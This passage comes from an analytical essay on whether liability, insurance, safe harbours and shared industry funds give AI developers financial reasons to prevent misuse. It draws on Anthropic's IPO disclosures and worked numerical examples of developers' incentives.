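Ohio's law relies most on paperwork. To qualify for its legal defence, a business must write and follow a cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The programme needs no outside test or approval. If the criminal in the hospital case had also stolen patients' records, an Ohio hospital that did this could use the defence if those patients sued. There seems to be no study of whether Ohio businesses have suffered fewer breaches since the law took effect.

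A written programme can improve security if people act on it, and the business has to prove that they did. But the programme is much weaker evidence of security than a test of whether an intruder can get in. The RISE Act's model cards would have the same limitation. The Future Society, in a comment that NTIA quotes, warned that even outside audits can turn into "liability-washing", in which companies seek audits to escape liability.

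Vaccine makers have to prove much more. Before selling a vaccine, a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe and effective, usually after trials involving thousands of people, and the government watches for side effects afterwards. Congress added the legal protection in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. An injured person must first claim from a federal fund and does not have to show that anyone was careless. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the fund. Claimants can refuse the award and sue, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design.

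Lawsuits against vaccine makers fell sharply, and the fund has paid out billions of dollars. It is much harder to tell whether the legal protection made vaccines safer or less safe, because it covered every maker at once and left no comparison group.

The vaccine scheme is the best model for protecting developers while still compensating victims, but it relies on facts that are hard to establish after an AI attack. The government knows how many doses each company sells, and the fund uses a table of recognised injuries that appear within set periods after vaccination. A parent can usually prove that a child received the vaccine. If a fund for AI misuse paid claims without similar proof that an AI system was involved, it would soon be compensating victims of ordinary computer crime.

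## Whether liability reaches a developer's finances

The tax on each vaccine dose turns rare injuries into a regular business cost. Supporters of developer liability hope it would similarly make AI safety a financial concern for developers, not only a reputational one. Misuse could affect a developer's finances through damages, insurance premiums, contracts, borrowing costs, or required disclosures to investors. So far, little of the cost of misuse seems to reach developers in any of these ways.

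### Damages, settlements and the accounts

Lawsuits can cost an AI developer a lot of money. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of illegally copying their books to train its models. A lawyer quoted in Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* put this at less than 1% of the company's value. Anthropic has grown fast since then. It took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and at that rate $1.5 billion is about eight days of revenue.

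The authors could list the books involved, an advantage that victims of misuse usually lack. The settlement initially covered about 500,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each. The hospital in the earlier example would first have to prove which model the criminal used, and its $20 million loss is less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue. A developer that expects to pay such claims still gains by spending $3 million to prevent one, but its senior managers might never hear about it.

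A disaster doesn't appear in a developer's accounts until after it has happened. Under the US accounting standard for legal losses, ASC 450-20, a company records a loss only when it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. If the loss is reasonably possible but not probable, the company describes it in the notes to its accounts and deducts nothing from profit. The event that causes the loss must also have taken place by the date of the accounts, so a company can't record a liability for an attack that somebody may carry out next year.

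The rule prevents companies from inventing losses to suit themselves, but it makes safety look like a poor investment. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on safeguards that remove a 1% chance of a $200 billion disaster. Its reported profit falls by $200 million that year. The accounts never included the $2 billion expected loss it avoided, so they show no matching gain. Managers can look beyond the accounts, and investors can mark down a company's shares because of a risk that its balance sheet omits, but they need some information about the risk first.

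### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs to sell shares to the American public. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that people could use its models to develop weapons, commit fraud and carry out cyberattacks, and that its filters and monitoring may be out of date, bypassed or accidentally switched off. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that how well the company verifies customers depends on how they get access. Anthropic also says in the filing that in September 2025 it caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to attack roughly 30 targets, a few of them successfully.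 CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause and might not be able to insure itself adequately.

The company's long list of warnings doesn't show that investors are paying less for its shares because of these risks. Securities law lets shareholders sue a company that misled them, so listing possible disasters partly protects the company. Investors also can't learn from a general warning how likely a disaster is or what it would cost. Investors reportedly ordered six times as many shares as were available, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

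Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants companies to publish a second prospectus about the risks to people other than investors. That would be more useful to a legislature than to a shareholder, who only needs to know which of those risks will cost the company money. By contrast, EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) highlights the warning that extra safety testing could hurt Anthropic's competitive position.

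The disclosures may matter more in court than on the stock market, because they add to the developer's public admissions that misuse is foreseeable.

Lenders could also charge for the risk. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt yields around 8.5%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If fear of misuse claims added a tenth of a percentage point to the interest on $20 billion of debt, the company would pay another $20 million a year, as much as the hospital lost. But nobody has shown that any of Anthropic's borrowing cost comes from the risk of misuse claims. Lenders have a more obvious reason to worry, because by the end of September the company had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing.

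An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects failures of AI agents to affect investors through legal liability and tighter regulation. This is plausible, but it concerns malfunction more than misuse, and it depends on courts holding developers liable.

### What insurers exclude and offer

Insurance is the usual way to turn a rare loss into a regular cost, because the developer pays the premium every year whether or not anything goes wrong. A developer with good safeguards might also pay a lower premium, which would reward testing without reducing victims' compensation.

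That requires an insurer willing to sell the cover. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that its insurance may not cover liability for misuse by third parties, and that after a catastrophe even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise, a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance had already failed to cover the whole of the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Semafor reports that some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds.

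Insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, Bloomberg Law reports. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. These figures overstate how far insurers have withdrawn so far, because an insurer can get an exclusion approved and not use it. AIG said in November 2025 that it had no plans to use its exclusions, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited.

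The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, not the few that develop frontier models. Some exclude any claim "arising out of" AI-generated output. If the hospital's own policy contained such a clause, its insurer could try to refuse the claim because a model wrote the ransomware.

New insurance policies written for AI fill some gaps in coverage, but often don't cover misuse. Some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, which would exclude an attack on a hospital. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain, which on a strict reading would rule out nearly every frontier model.

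A business that can't buy insurance may instead ask the developer for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the business's losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given some indemnities with no upper limit. An indemnity could bring the cost of misuse back to the developer if, for example, the criminal had used a security product that another company built on the model. The hospital could sue that company, which could then claim the money from the developer. Indemnities don't have this effect when the criminal is the developer's own customer. The developer's terms might require him to repay whatever it loses through his misuse, but he has no money to do so.

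### The record of cyber insurance

Even if insurers fully covered misuse, they might not make developers more careful. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurance to follow the pattern of cyber insurance, which has done little in more than two decades to reduce policyholders' exposure to attack.

Cyber insurers began without good data, because most organisations did not have to report attacks and preferred to keep them quiet. Insurers judged a customer's security mainly by a long questionnaire, which did not show how well the customer had set up its defences. They therefore based most premiums on revenue or industry. They did not foresee the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled the price for many customers when it came.

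Insurance priced by revenue can leave a company with less reason to take care than if it had no insurance. Suppose a $3 million round of red-teaming would save a developer's insurer $5 million in expected claims. If the premium depends only on revenue, the developer gets none of that saving and skips the test. It would run the test if the insurer cut the premium by $4 million in return, but the insurer would need to be able to tell that the test was good.

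Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers whom insurers supplied after a cyberattack sometimes avoided recording which defences had worked, in case the details helped a plaintiff. This reduced the policyholder's liability, but it also made later attacks harder to prevent, because insurers could not learn from those claims. An AI developer's insurer would have the same reason to discourage written findings.

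In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and insurers have agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, though he finished the underlying research before joining it.

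He argues that AI is in one respect easier to insure than nuclear power was at first, because an insurer can attack a working model quite cheaply and see what happens. That works for common weaknesses, but insurers can learn little from red-teaming about the rare ones that could cause a catastrophe. They may also be unable to test the most dangerous models. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected users because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Ed Pocock of the insurance broker Gallagher says that the outsiders whose judgement reinsurers rely on could not examine it.

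Trout replies, more convincingly, that crude premiums still discourage some risk. A premium based on revenue or usage rises as the developer gains customers. It therefore charges the developer for releasing a model widely, a factor that Weil says negligence law neglects. But it rewards the developer for having fewer customers, not for testing its model.

Trout's evidence from other industries is encouraging but hard to interpret. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000. Workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after states made employers liable for injuries and insurers sent in inspectors. But factories were modernising at the same time, and nuclear plants also had government inspectors, so the safety record can't be credited to insurers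 alone. Both cases also had clear rules about who paid. Trout wants equally clear rules for AI catastrophes, with no need to prove carelessness, so that insurers concentrate on preventing harm instead of winning lawsuits.

### When the developer cannot pay

A company also can't lose more than it has, so once the damage exceeds its assets, it has no financial reason to prevent anything worse. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance, without precautions, that misuse or malfunction will cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety regimes, which cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million.

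The table shows the expected totals under strict liability. The developer's total is based on the cost of the regime and the chance of losing its $5 billion, while society's is based on the full $200 billion.

| Cost of safety regime | Remaining risk | Developer's expected total | Society's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
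| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer picks the cheapest regime, although the most expensive one would save society about $1.6 billion.

Ramakrishnan uses the example to defend a negligence rule. A developer can escape liability under that rule by taking care, so he thinks it has a significant incentive to adopt either of the better regimes. He adds that the company's lawyers can tell its executives that good testing offers some protection from bankruptcy, which they couldn't say under strict liability.

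His figures support this only for the middle regime. If courts would accept that regime as reasonable care, the developer can pay $50 million for it and expect no liability, which is better than the $60 million total for the cheapest regime. If courts would accept only the $200 million regime, the developer is better off staying with the cheapest one and risking bankruptcy, so the stricter standard leads it to take less care.

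A safe harbour has the same limit, because a developer will not spend more to qualify for it than the expected liability it removes. Offering this developer complete immunity for adopting the $200 million regime would achieve nothing, since the developer would have to spend another $190 million to remove an expected liability of $50 million. Immunity for adopting the $50 million regime would give it enough reason to do so. That would halve the risk, and the victims would give up a claim to at most $5 billion of their $200 billion loss.

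With more assets the developer has more to lose, so it takes better precautions even without immunity. Under strict liability in this example, its choices would be:

| Developer's assets | Regime chosen without immunity | Regime chosen if the $200 million one earns full immunity |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $8 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $8 billion to $30 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
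| $30 billion to $37.5 billion | $50 million | $200 million |
| Above $37.5 billion | $200 million | $200 million |

Immunity for the best regime improves safety only between $30 billion and $37.5 billion. It is too small an incentive to change the developer's choice below that range, and above it the developer would have chosen the best regime anyway, so immunity only takes away the victims' claim.

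*7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch) reports that Anthropic held roughly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. That is well above the band, so strict liability alone would be enough to make a company like Anthropic choose the $200 million regime. Victims might not get all of that money, because suppliers with long computing contracts would also claim it. But the owners also stand to lose the value of the company itself. CBS News puts its expected value at more than $1 trillion, though much of that could disappear after a disaster.

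Even the richest developers could not pay for a disaster as costly as the coronavirus pandemic. Trout cites an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, and $132 billion would cover less than 1% of that. Smaller companies with a few billion dollars may soon have models just as dangerous. But every frontier developer can afford to pay for the damage from an attack on a single hospital, so inability to pay is no reason to abandon ordinary liability.

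### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require a small developer to insure against catastrophe, as Weil proposes, so that the developer stands to lose more. Suppose the developer with $5 billion must also buy $40 billion of cover, at a premium equal to the insurer's expected loss. The premium would be $400 million under the cheapest regime, $200 million under the middle one and $40 million under the best. Adding the cost of each regime and the expected loss of the developer's own assets gives totals of $460 million, $275 million and $245 million, so the developer now chooses the best regime.

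The result depends on the insurer being able to tell the three regimes apart. If it charged the same premium for all of them, the developer would go back to the cheapest. Independent testing could help the insurer distinguish them, and so achieve what people want from a safe harbour. A developer that passed would pay less for insurance, and victims would keep their claims.

The amount of cover is a bigger obstacle. In this example, the developer would need at least $32.5 billion of cover before it had a reason to choose the best regime. Trout happens to give the same figure for insurers' losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers then quickly limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the government had to step in. Few insurers would willingly risk a loss of that size on a single AI developer.

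Rich developers could avoid the insurance market by setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Trout says Google and Microsoft already have them. A captive can set money aside, but it is hardly an independent check on its owner. A law that let developers meet an insurance requirement with a captive would mostly burden smaller developers.

Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. No single developer would control it, and it could set safety standards and pay for research that benefits them all. If developers refused, he would have the government make the insurance mandatory and more or less force insurers to provide it through a joint company. Nuclear power in the United States uses both kinds of insurer.

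Either one would concentrate a lot of power in a few hands. Developers would in effect need to belong to a mutual to operate, and established developers would set the terms for newcomers. Trout notes that American law would not protect a mutual that arbitrarily shut a company out, but high premiums for new members could have much the same effect.

### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, goes further and proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the rest of the industry should have to cover the remainder. He models this proposal on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

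Suppose the developer in Ramakrishnan's example has four competitors with $95 billion between them. After a catastrophe, victims could collect up to $100 billion instead of $5 billion. The developer's own calculation doesn't change, because it still can't lose more than $5 billion. But under the cheapest regime, its competitors have a 1% chance of losing $95 billion, an expected loss of $950 million. Under the best regime, their expected loss falls to $95 million. They would save an expected $855 million if the developer spent another $190 million on safety, so they have good reason to insist on it or even pay for it.

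Friedman expects this pressure to lead to agreements on testing, outside audits and shared safety tools, and suggests exempting those agreements from competition law. But the four competitors would need to know which regime the developer was using, and no company wants its rivals inspecting its unreleased models. Each would also prefer the other three to do the monitoring. If all five companies could agree on an independent evaluator and pay it jointly, that could solve both problems.

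A developer might take more risks if its competitors share its liability. Friedman's main proposal is that competitors pay nothing until the responsible developer has run out of money. He worries, however, that bankruptcy might destroy a company close to an important safety discovery, or pass its technology to somebody worse. He therefore also considers having competitors start paying at a fixed threshold, or treating their payments as loans. His main proposal seems safer, because any developer near bankruptcy could claim to be close to such a discovery.

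Friedman wants to divide the cost among competitors according to how risky each one is, and suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure how big a developer is, so a careful developer would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. Cyber premiums had the same weakness. The formula could instead give credit for independent tests, so that a developer that passed would owe a smaller share, without reducing what victims receive.

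The scheme also depends on ordinary liability working. As Friedman says, if courts rarely hold developers liable, their competitors face little risk of having to pay. If a safe harbour made the first developer immune, there would be no unpaid damages for the others to share.

### Reputation as a rival explanation

Developers were red-teaming their models and closing dangerous accounts well before any court had made one pay for misuse. They may have been preparing partly for future lawsuits, but fear of damages can't easily explain all of these precautions. Ramakrishnan's evidence from other industries suggests that concern for reputation probably explains more. Some developers may also take precautions because they believe it is right. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its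 conduct affects.

Reputation also has limits as a deterrent, however. It works only when the public learns which model a criminal used, and the hospital might never find out. Reputational damage also spreads to companies that did nothing wrong. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any developer's model could damage the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power. The careless developer therefore bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, just as it bears only part of a loss that it cannot pay in full.

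Liability suits can also harm a developer's reputation. The Raine family's lawsuit drew attention to the claim that OpenAI had cut short its safety tests, and it did so before any jury had considered damages. A safe harbour that ended such suits early would spare a developer the bad publicity as well as the financial cost.

The Florida State University cases may provide some evidence about which matters more. If the courts rule that OpenAI owed the victims no duty, and developers then spend less on monitoring, the threat of damages was probably part of the reason they monitored. If their spending doesn't change, the threat probably had little effect, and a promise to remove it would not persuade them to test much more.
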